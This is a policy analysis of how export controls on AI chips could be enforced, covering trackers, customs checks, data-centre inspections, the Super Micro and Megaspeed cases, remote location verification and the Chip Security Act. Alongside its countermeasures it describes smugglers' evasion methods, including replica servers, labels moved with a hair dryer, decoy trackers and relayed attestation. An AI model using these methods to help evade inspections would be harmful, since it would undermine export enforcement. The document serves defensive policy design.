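Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had also secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips that they considered at high risk of diversion. The devices were usually in the packaging, but in at least one case they were inside the servers as well.

A tracker can show where a shipment went even if its papers are false. If the tracker in a crate bound for Johor starts transmitting from Hong Kong, investigators learn that someone diverted the crate and perhaps which warehouse received it. They can then look for other shipments to the same address. The tracking record may also help prosecutors show that a seller's account of a delivery was false.

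A tracker shows only its own location, which may not be the server's. If it is in the packaging, it stops following the server once someone unpacks it. A metal container can block its signal, and its battery will run out. Smugglers know about the devices, and Reuters described resellers finding and removing them from Dell and Super Micro servers. A careful smuggler could also leave a tracker running in the approved warehouse in Johor and send the servers elsewhere, which would mislead investigators into thinking the servers were still there.

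Investigators also have to decide when to seize a crate. If they seize it as soon as it leaves its expected route, they recover the servers but may identify only a driver and a forwarder. Waiting could lead them to the buyer, but the crate might enter China first, and American officers can't recover it there.

A hidden tracker that transmits from another country without its government's knowledge may offend that government, even if the crate belongs to a smuggler. An honest customer who finds one may wonder what else the manufacturer or the US government has hidden in the hardware. Trackers are therefore better suited to a few shipments already under investigation than to routine monitoring. Open tracking that buyers must accept before delivery would cause less offence, but smugglers would then know to look for the device.

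### Delay, detention and lost trade

The cost of a border check depends mainly on how long it takes. Suppose a chip earns $3 an hour in rent. A shipment of 30 servers with eight chips each then loses:

30 × 8 × $3 × 24 = $17,280 a day

The October shipment was worth about $12.1 million, so a one-day search would have cost about 0.14% of its value. If the benefit of stopping a shipment equals its price, such searches are worthwhile when at least one in 700 finds a diverted shipment. A three-week detention would cost about $363,000, so about one in 33 would need to stop a diverted shipment. The price of the hardware is a crude measure of the benefit, and the calculation leaves out officers' wages. But it suggests that customs can justify briefly searching many shipments, and should have good evidence before holding one for weeks.

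The 30-day notice in section 12 could delay a shipment longer than any search. An exporter who plans ahead can give notice before the servers are ready and lose little time, but one who needs to send a replacement server abroad quickly faces a longer wait unless the ministry's five-day target lets the shipment leave early.

Wrongful detention mostly hurts the owner. Malaysia's 2010 bill allows officers to search and seize without a warrant in some circumstances, and includes a clause headed "No costs or damages arising from seizure to be recoverable". If courts apply that strictly, an honest company whose servers customs holds for three weeks has to absorb the loss. This gives customs officers less reason to hurry and encourages companies to send their next shipment through another country.

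The main danger of cargo checks for a transit state is losing business, because its airports earn money from cargo that could easily go elsewhere. The bank CIMB estimated that the November US licence rule could reduce Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That estimate assumes disruption at data centres, and checking a few suspicious shipments should cost far less. Smugglers can also change airports, so strict checks in Kuala Lumpur may send them through Bangkok unless Thailand adopts similar checks.

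Despite these drawbacks, border checks can stop servers while officials still know where they are. Malaysian customs took possession of 102 servers in 2026, while Singapore's investigators had to ask two other governments where the servers in their case had gone. Once a server is in China, recovering it would depend on the Chinese authorities, who inspect imported chips for their own purposes. This is a good reason to let officers detain a crate on moderate suspicion, provided they must act quickly. Malaysia could, for example, limit the permit check to a few working days and compensate the owner for any further delay if the shipment turns out to be lawful.

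## Inspecting chips at the data centre

An inspector at a buyer's data centre has to find particular servers among many similar ones, usually with the buyer's own staff as guides. Avellar and Grunewald describe a procedure for these visits and suggest keeping them for high-risk exports because they take so much labour. The Super Micro case suggests that some buyers also work hard to prepare for them.

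### Preparing the visit

Before the visit, the operator sends the inspector the export licence, the statement of who will use the chips, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and logs of what it has received and sent out. It also sends the names and credentials of the people who will show the inspector around. Some problems are visible in these documents. If the Johor operator's logs show 2,000 servers arriving but its rack map has space for 1,500, it should explain where the other 500 are before the inspector travels.

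The inspector also needs the server builder's list of serial numbers, but can't rely on the builder's help. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November 2026 that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent with its investigation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. Super Micro said it had been responsive. Without any list, the inspector can still detect a large fraud from the size of the building, as Avellar and Grunewald point out.

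BIS must then decide how much warning to give. A dishonest operator can use the notice period to move labels from genuine servers to fake ones. If moving a label takes five minutes, one person who knows the inspector's sample of 29 servers in advance can prepare 29 fakes in about two and a half hours. An operator who doesn't know the sample would have to prepare all 2,000, which would take 167 hours, or about a week for four people. So BIS can get much of the benefit of a surprise visit by announcing the date a day or two ahead and keeping the sample secret until the inspector is in the hall.

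An unannounced visit would leave the operator no time to coach its staff or bring in fake equipment. But a BIS officer abroad needs the host government's consent, and a guard who has never heard of BIS may turn the officer away even if the operator has nothing to hide. As a compromise, BIS could agree on the week with the host government and tell the operator only on the morning of the visit.

A BIS officer could bring an engineer from the server builder to the inspection, who knows the hardware and might recognise a fake at once. The officer should choose which servers to examine, and the engineer should not work for the sales office that handles the customer.

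### In the server hall

On arrival, the inspector compares the guides' identity papers with the names the operator supplied. This catches anyone the operator did not list, but an operator who is part of the fraud can list the false name. If a guide claims to work for a law firm, the inspector should call the firm on a number that did not come from the operator.

Next, the inspector counts the servers. At four servers per rack and 15 seconds per rack, counting 2,000 servers would take about two hours, so there is little reason to count only some of them. The count would reveal a large shortage, but not whose servers they were or whether the cases were empty.

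The inspector checks a random sample of serial numbers from the builder's list against the machines in the hall. It also helps to pick a few machines in the hall and look for their numbers on the list. An operator who had borrowed servers from a neighbour for the day would pass a count of the machines, but the borrowed servers' numbers would not be on the list.

A lifted corner, old glue or a crooked sticker suggests that someone has moved a label. But heat softens glue, so a careful person can remove a sticker in one piece, and an undamaged label is weak evidence that nobody has moved it. A better test is to compare the label with the serial numbers that the server's software reports for the machine and its chips. These are harder to change than a sticker, though someone who controls the software could still falsify them.

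The inspector can read those numbers only if the server works. Avellar and Grunewald recommend physically testing that equipment works, and the inspector could do this by running a short calculation on each sampled server and checking whether all eight chips become busy. Testing one server is enough to detect the fraud if every server in the hall is fake. If half are fake, testing five at random gives a 97% chance of finding at least one.

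An honest buyer may keep new servers in a warehouse until its data centre is ready. The test is harder there because an ordinary wall socket supplies only a fraction of the power an AI server needs. The inspector could open some boxes, look for the chips and weigh the servers, but a correct weight is weak evidence because someone could fill a fake with scrap metal. A better option would be to pick a few boxes at random and go with them to a data centre with enough power to run the servers.

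### Confirming the chip's identity

The strongest test is attestation, a chip's proof of its own identity. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then using attestation to confirm the result, because someone can forge a serial number. An advanced AI chip holds a secret cryptographic key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector uses the manufacturer's records to check that the signature belongs to the expected chip. Because the number is new each time, the operator can't replay an old answer. A fake chip doesn't have the key, and copying the key from the genuine chip would mean breaking into hardware designed to protect it.

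A determined smuggler could use a fake server to forward the inspector's number to the genuine server in China, which would send back a real signature. To make this much harder, the inspector can unplug the server from the network before the test and connect it to an inspection laptop instead.

An honest operator may object to the interruption. A training run can use every server in the hall, so pausing one may stop them all. At a rent of $3 an hour for each chip, stopping all 16,000 chips costs $48,000 an hour. If an inspector tested 29 servers one after another, at ten minutes each, the operator could lose about $230,000. Testing all 29 at once would cut the loss to about $8,000, and testing them between jobs might cost almost nothing.

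### Interviews and the report

Interviews can expose a hall that looks right but does no computing. A hall with 16,000 working chips should need to replace dozens of them a year, so its technicians should remember some failures and have the paperwork. The inspector can ask two technicians separately about the last failure. The inspector can also ask who has remote access to the chips and check the answer against the operator's contracts and bills.

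During the visit, the inspector photographs the equipment and saves images of the matching inventory records. Avellar and Grunewald propose that each photograph carry the time and place, and that BIS keep all the photographs in one database. The inspector should use a BIS camera, because the operator could change the time and place that its own camera records. Photographs can also show on a later visit that someone has changed a label, for example if a server with a particular scratch has a different serial number six months later. Inspectors could also put a numbered seal on each server they examine, to help them identify it on later visits.

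The final report lists the chips the inspector checked, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and what BIS should do next. It should also list the tests, because a favourable rating from BIS could mean that the inspector tested 29 servers cryptographically or only read some stickers, which would justify much less confidence.

Counting the servers and checking and testing the sample would take about five hours in total, and interviews might take another two, so two inspectors could do the whole procedure in a day, plus travel. That is a reasonable amount of work for a hall worth more than $450 million, if each server is priced at $227,000, as in an earlier smuggling case.

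### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro, a California server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was its co-founder, a director and a senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The charges appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

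Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got a company in Southeast Asia, which the court papers call Company-1, to order servers in its own name for buyers in China. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, about a fifth of the two-year total.

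The buyer's growing orders attracted attention inside Super Micro. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarises the indictment, compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds. They also accuse Chang of managing access during audits, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, to make it seem that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

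Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025. Prosecutors say that by then the real servers had gone to China and the defendants had filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer visited to carry out a post-shipment verification. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas for that visit by unpacking them, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and putting them back in Super Micro boxes. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

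The prosecutors describe the December display as an attempt to pass the inspection. They did not say in March whether it had fooled the officer.

### What Sun admitted and what Liaw denies

Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*. Sun changed his plea on Thursday 8 October 2026, and a court filing disclosed the change the next day. He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express. The March charges had only three counts against each man, none of them for obstruction.

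The details of Sun's plea agreement with prosecutors are not public, and the court expects to sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. His plea is strong evidence that a smuggling conspiracy existed, but it does not establish every detail in the indictment, such as the hair dryer, or prove that Liaw took part. Liaw still denies the charges, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them.

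The judge first set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026, but it was later moved to March 2027. Some articles still gave the old date in October. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reported the new date from a hearing on 10 June, and Fortune (2026) confirmed it in August. Liaw's lawyer had told the court that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena and that its response could produce documents important to the defence.

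Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company said the alleged conduct breached its policies and controls. It put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later argued that the men had deceived the company too. The alleged use of replicas to deceive the company's own auditors gives his argument some support, but a company can have honest compliance staff and still give its salespeople too much power over them.

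### Which steps would have exposed the deception

The following table matches each alleged deception with the step most likely to have exposed it. The accusations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

| Alleged deception | Whom prosecutors accuse | Step most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Records naming Company-1 as the end user | All three, with Company-1 executives | Interviews with technicians; contracts and bills for the computing power |
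| False leases for data-centre space | Chang | Document review, with a call to the landlord and a visit to the space |
| A "friendly" auditor | Chang | Choice of inspector by someone outside the sales business |
| Managed access during audits | Chang | A random sample kept secret until the visit |
| Thousands of replica servers | All three | Switching on a few machines; attestation |
| Moved labels and serial numbers | Sun and an unnamed broker | Label inspection; comparison with the numbers stored in the server |
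| A false law-firm assistant | One of the three | A call to the law firm |

Switching machines on looks like the most valuable step, because a replica that performs like a server with eight H200s would need eight H200s, or something nearly as good. Replicas that only look genuine are cheap. If one costs $1,000, 2,000 of them cost about as much as nine genuine servers. A smuggler who expects a count will build enough replicas to pass it, and one who expects an inspector to read labels will add labels.

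Keeping the servers in a warehouse was itself a warning sign. At $3 an hour for each chip, 2,000 idle servers lose about $1.15 million a day in rent. An honest company could keep them in boxes for a few weeks if its building was late. Leaving them there from August to December would cost roughly $140 million, and most companies would try to rent space elsewhere or sell the servers before losing that much.

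The relabelling in December suggests another weakness. Some of the replicas had already stood in for servers in August, so the new labels may have matched a different set of serial numbers, though prosecutors have not explained the reason. If so, a smuggler needs only enough replicas for one visit and can reuse them to account for many more servers over a year. Seals from the August audit would have made this harder, provided the company gave its photographs and seal numbers to BIS. An inspector could also have asked to see the warehouse's recent camera recordings.

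None of the steps prevents a senior executive from cancelling the inspection or overruling its results. Super Micro's compliance staff had apparently noticed that something was wrong, and if prosecutors are right, the failure came afterwards. A server builder could require its board's audit committee to approve the release of any shipment that compliance staff have put on hold. This would slow some legitimate sales, but an executive who wanted the sale could not approve it alone.

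The visits also came late. The $510 million of servers had left by mid-May, about three months before the company's audit and seven months before the Commerce Department's. Even a perfect inspection in December could only have stopped later orders. For a risky customer, the builder could send 500 servers at a time and hold the next batch until an inspector had seen the last one running. At $227,000 each, a batch would be worth about $114 million, the most the builder could lose before noticing. If each check delayed the next 500 servers by two weeks, the lost rent would be about $4 million, or 3.5% of their price. That is too expensive to do for every customer, but seems reasonable for one whose orders suddenly rise and whose data centre nobody has visited.

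### The Megaspeed case

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say they know where the missing servers went. By contrast, nobody has shown publicly that any of the Nvidia hardware imported by Megaspeed is missing. The Singapore cloud company imported $4.6 billion of it between 2022 and 2025.

Megaspeed was formerly 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to state-backed investors, and changed its name in March 2023. It came under suspicion because US officials noticed that it had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. At $227,000 a server, $4.6 billion would buy about 20,000 servers, which would need roughly 260 megawatts with cooling. These estimates are rough because Megaspeed also offers newer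 Nvidia systems with different prices and power needs.

There are innocent explanations for such a gap. Some of the hardware may be networking equipment, which adds to the import bill but contains no AI chips. Megaspeed may keep servers in storage or in rented space it has not disclosed. It also has subsidiaries in Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia, the United States and Australia, so an inspector who visited only one country would expect to find fewer chips than the group had bought.

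The company's accounts are unusual as well. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports, from the company's business filings, that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. A chip rented at $3 an hour all year earns about $26,000, so about 11,000 chips in constant use would earn that revenue. If most of the $3 billion was hardware, Megaspeed would have had about 100,000 chips. It may have received many of them late in the year, or charged less, so the accounts don't show diversion either. But they do give an inspector reason to ask when each batch arrived and when its first customer began paying.

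### What the inspections of Megaspeed show

In a December 2025 statement, reposted in November 2026, Megaspeed said that inspections and reviews by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. Nvidia has also said it found no evidence of diversion.

These statements could all be true even if most of the hardware was never checked. If Megaspeed had 20,000 servers at ten sites, and inspectors visited one site and found all 2,000 servers that should have been there, they could correctly report no evidence of diversion after checking a tenth of the total. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* points out that Megaspeed has not said how many chips it owns, which models they are or what BIS examined. Without that information, outsiders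 can't tell whether the inspections were thorough.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed-related hardware had left the country. But his trade ministry is still investigating whether Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary that rents space in Malaysian data centres, re-exported any of its chips. The ministry says it has never given Speedmatrix an export permit, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Any chips Speedmatrix exported after the permit rule began in July 2025 would therefore have lacked the required permit. Earlier exports might have been legal.

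Singapore said on 31 October 2026 that it was still investigating Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*. Its police are applying Singapore law, so their findings will not settle whether the company broke American export rules.

Nvidia's own review now needs an outside check. On 8 November, Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation after reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort". The reports concerned his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* reports that China denies any such effort and that Nvidia had "no reason to believe" anyone had compromised national security or its secrets. The board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November,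 and the company's filing did not give a reason, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). None of this is evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips, but Nvidia already had a commercial reason to think well of a large customer, and the reports make it harder to rely on Nvidia's review alone.

On 12 November, Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance. The United States blacklisted the company 12 days later, which shows that the announcement did not satisfy BIS. A listing is an administrative decision, not a court's finding of guilt.

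A census could still settle much of the argument if the law firm designed it well. The firm would need the serial numbers from Nvidia and the server builders, and it would have to cover every country at about the same time, or servers could be moved between sites and counted twice. Recording each chip's attested identity would reveal any double counting, even if someone had changed the labels. The firm would also have to trace the buyers of any chips that Megaspeed had sold. Megaspeed would have to agree in advance to let the firm give BIS the full results, because as the firm's client it could otherwise keep an embarrassing result private.

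## Checking a chip's location remotely

To count Megaspeed's chips reliably, its law firm would need people in several countries at about the same time. If the chips supported remote location checks, the firm could check all the running chips in a day from one office. The main method is delay-based location verification, which times a chip's response to a message to calculate how far away it could be.

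### From reply time to distance

Suppose BIS wants to check that an H200 is in the Johor hall, about 30 km from central Singapore. A trusted computer in Singapore, called a landmark server, runs the same attestation test as an inspector in the hall, but also measures the time between sending the random number and receiving the signed reply. The signature identifies the chip, and the measured time puts an upper limit on how far the chip can be from the server.

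Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

A 5-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 500 km of the server. Even Hainan, in the far south of China, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The chip can't be in mainland China, though it could be in Johor, Kuala Lumpur or Sumatra. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector might allow 750 km instead of 500, which would still exclude China.

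A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km of the landmark server, a range that includes both Johor and Shanghai. The chip may be in Shanghai, or in Johor on a busy network that sends its traffic by a long route. The chip also needs time to sign the number, which the server can't separate from travel time. These delays make a chip look further away than it is, so the server can repeat the test many times and keep only the fastest reply. A single reply in 5 milliseconds is enough to show that the chip is within 500 km. If every reply is slow, BIS has a reason to question the operator but no proof of where the chip is.

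Timing the reply also detects a fake server that forwards the test to the genuine chip in China, because the extra distance would delay the reply.

The method works less well close to the Chinese border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from it, so a landmark server there could rule out China only if the reply came back within about 1.4 milliseconds. A server in the same city as the data centre might get replies that fast, but one in Singapore is too far away. This is a practical problem because one of the smuggling routes that C4ADS traced included Vietnam.

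### Cost and weaknesses

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. For 100,000 chips, the highest server estimate is $125 per chip each year, or about 0.4% of a $30,000 price. The cost per chip should fall with more chips, since they could share most of the same servers.

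Engineers have built a rudimentary version of this location check for Nvidia's H100. The chip's ability to prove its identity also has commercial uses, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so the method mostly adds a clock and some servers to an existing feature. The prototype shows that the principle works on real hardware, but not how well it would resist someone trying to defeat it.

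Because only a running chip can respond, tracking devices in the cargo have to cover the journey from the factory to the rack. Adding delay to a chip's responses can hide where it is, though it can't make the chip look closer. An unusually fast connection can mislead an inspector who assumes ordinary network speeds instead of the physical limit. Someone who gained control of a landmark server could falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting these problems with a registry that ties each chip to a particular site, and with dense networks of servers near the places with the highest risk of diversion.

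The registry matters most because smugglers are unlikely to let a chip in Shenzhen reply to a location check. If BIS looked only at the replies, it would see thousands of legally held chips and none of the smuggled ones. With a list of the chips that should reply, it can treat a missing reply as a warning sign.

### Nvidia's software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, which it described as "opt-in". The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

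The product is now called Fleet Intelligence. A small program that the customer installs on its servers collects basic information about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that customers use the product to produce evidence for government audits and Nvidia's own visits, and that it is neither a GPS tracker nor a remote off switch. It infers location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free, that its code is public, and that Nvidia also markets it as a way to spot failing hardware.

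On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already described a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. The November requirement does not mention American companies, or foreign companies that run AI servers for their own use, so the software seems to remain optional for them. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for neoclouds that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

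Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a useful start, but Megaspeed's imports alone could amount to about 160,000 chips, based on the rough price used earlier. Some resellers may welcome the requirement. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would promise to install the software if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

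The arrangement also leaves Nvidia checking its own customers. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by running a few landmark servers itself and comparing their measurements with Nvidia's. It could also ask Nvidia for a monthly list of chips that have never reported or have stopped reporting, which would be more useful to an inspector than the total number of chips covered.

### Cameras, walkthroughs and returned chips

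Fixed cameras can monitor servers for months after an inspector leaves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to monitor nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at stands for testing missile engines. In a data centre, an inspector would confirm which servers were in the racks, and the cameras would show whether anyone later removed them.

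The operator might replace the live picture with a false one, perhaps made with AI. Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that hold a cryptographic identity, so that the auditor knows which device sent the pictures. They would also place each camera in view of another, which would record any visible tampering. Laser scanners around the racks could detect movement independently of the video. Data centres cannot buy the agency's own cameras. The researchers found one commercial model that seemed suitable, but could not confirm that it records its location or the time.

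Permanent cameras are also more intrusive than a yearly visit. They may record customers' equipment and staff movements, and the operator has to trust the auditor to keep the recordings safe. They make most sense where BIS has a specific reason to worry that servers will be removed after an inspection, as it might in China, where visits must take place within 180 days of shipment.

In a video walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor directs them. The auditor might ask to see the outside of the building, then a particular rack, then the serial number on the third server down. To show that the video is live, the employee can hold up a code that the auditor has just sent. Checking a sample of 29 servers takes about two and a half hours at five minutes each, so one auditor could do two sites a day. At that rate, checking all 55 of Malaysia's working data centres would take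 five and a half weeks, compared with nearly five months for two travelling inspectors.

The weakness of a video walkthrough is that the auditor can't touch the hardware. The replicas in the Super Micro case carried convincing labels and might have looked genuine on video. A walkthrough is much stronger if the auditor also asks for a sampled server to be switched on and times its chips' replies. The video shows that the hall exists and roughly how many machines are in it, while the replies show that the sampled chips are genuine and nearby.

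A random return request gives a holder 24 to 48 hours to send a specific chip to a US embassy. Such requests avoid most of these doubts because someone working for the US government handles the chip. The holder would have to use an established courier, which makes it harder to send the chip from somewhere it shouldn't be. A smuggler might still bring a single chip back from China in time, so a 24-hour deadline is a much better test than a 48-hour one.

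If a chip rents for $3 an hour, its owner loses about $500 when it is away for a week. If technicians shut down the chip's eight-chip server for four hours to remove it and another four to reinstall it, the owner loses roughly $200 more. A request for 29 chips would therefore cost about $20,000, or less if BIS lent replacements. The government would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

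| Method | Main cost | Intrusion | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based verification | Up to $12.5 million a year for the whole server network | Low | A particular running chip is within a certain distance |
| Fixed cameras | Equipment at every site, and someone to review alerts | High during installation, then constant recording | Nobody has visibly moved the servers since the last inspection |
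| Video walkthrough | Half a day for an auditor and an employee | Moderate; outsiders see inside the hall | The hall exists and its servers have the right labels |
| Random return request | About $700 a chip for the owner, plus secure embassy facilities | Moderate; the owner loses the chip for several days | A particular chip is genuine and was probably in the country |

Avellar and Grunewald rate the timing method and return requests as highly effective and both kinds of video as medium. Return requests also complement the timing method, because a powered-off chip in a warehouse can't answer a message but its owner can still send it to an embassy.

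### The Chip Security Act

Congress has spent more than a year considering whether to make location checks compulsory. Eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster led the group, and Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

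The first version of the bill was strict. The Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days after the bill became law to require "location verification" on the chips it covered. By July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) offered several ways to comply: the timing method, periodic audits at the buyer's site, or periodic certificates from an American company that it still had secure control of the chips. Commerce could also accept other mechanisms.

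The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. Commerce would have a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. A separate rule, also due within a year, would require reports to BIS when a mechanism failed to provide this verification or when there was evidence of tampering.

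Commerce would choose the mechanism, so the law might produce a worldwide system of landmark servers or little more than a regular stocktake. The law would do little about chips already abroad, since on a plain reading the requirement applies only when a chip is next exported or changes hands. It would not affect chips already smuggled into China.

Stronger protections could take much longer. Commerce would have two years to study them, then up to two more to require them, if it decided to. If the bill became law in December 2026 with those deadlines, they might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, criticises these delays and the word "periodic", arguing that inspections at regular intervals give smugglers time to prepare. She is right about regular intervals, but the quoted text would let Commerce choose random dates.

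By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defence package, according to people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the bill had changed very little. The package's final text was not yet public and Congress still had to pass it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

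#### The case for the act

Supporters argue that American officials can't enforce export controls on chips without knowing where the chips are. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said the Chip Security Act would protect American industry and limit adversaries' access to computing power, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. His committee had concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model. Supporters also point to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called on the government to explore location verification.

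The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September 2026 that the timing method was the cheapest of the act's options, according to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review. The magazine also considered the method the hardest to evade. If both are right, Commerce would have little reason to choose paper certificates, except for chips that are not yet running.

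#### Objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster recalled the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

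Nvidia made it easier to believe him when, eight months after the association's letter, it began to require location software from some of its customers. "Untested" is a fairer word than "infeasible", because customers who install software voluntarily are a poor test of whether it can catch smugglers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction, classing the addition of location features to chip firmware as a well-defined technical problem and the enforcement of export controls as a much messier one.

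Nvidia has also questioned whether chip diversion is large enough to justify a law. According to Infobae, it said in October 2026 that the diversion found by authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. But prosecutors allege that in the Super Micro case alone, $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of all smuggling through 2025 is the equivalent of 290,000 H100s.

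The security objection is more serious. In August 2025, soon after Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about alleged hidden functions in its chips, the company said its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor gives hidden access to it. Nvidia argued that hackers could exploit either.

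This is a strong argument against kill switches, but the act would cover only locating chips and would give nobody the power to disable them. A location check also needn't be secret. Still, attackers can probe any software that answers outside messages, and a flaw in it could affect every chip that uses it. Avellar and Grunewald propose limiting this risk by giving the software only a narrow connection to the rest of the chip. Manufacturers could also publish the code, as Nvidia has done with Fleet Intelligence, so that outside experts can look for flaws.

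The distinction between a location check and a kill switch may become harder to maintain. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. A chip that stopped working without a valid licence would have something much closer to a kill switch, and Nvidia's objection would be stronger. Buyers may reasonably worry that a location check is the first step towards remote control, so Congress could make the check easier to accept by explicitly forbidding its use to disable chips.

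### From an alarm to a visit

The timing method can provide the first alarm in the layered system that Avellar and Grunewald suggest, and return requests fit between the video check and the visit:

1. The landmark servers contact every registered chip once a day. A chip that replies quickly enough needs no further attention.
2. If a chip stays silent, or replies too slowly, for two weeks, the operator has a few days to explain. It might show a repair record or a warehouse receipt.
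3. If the explanation is missing or covers many chips, an auditor asks to see those chips on video and to have a few of them switched on.
4. If doubts remain, BIS asks for several of the chips by serial number within 24 hours.
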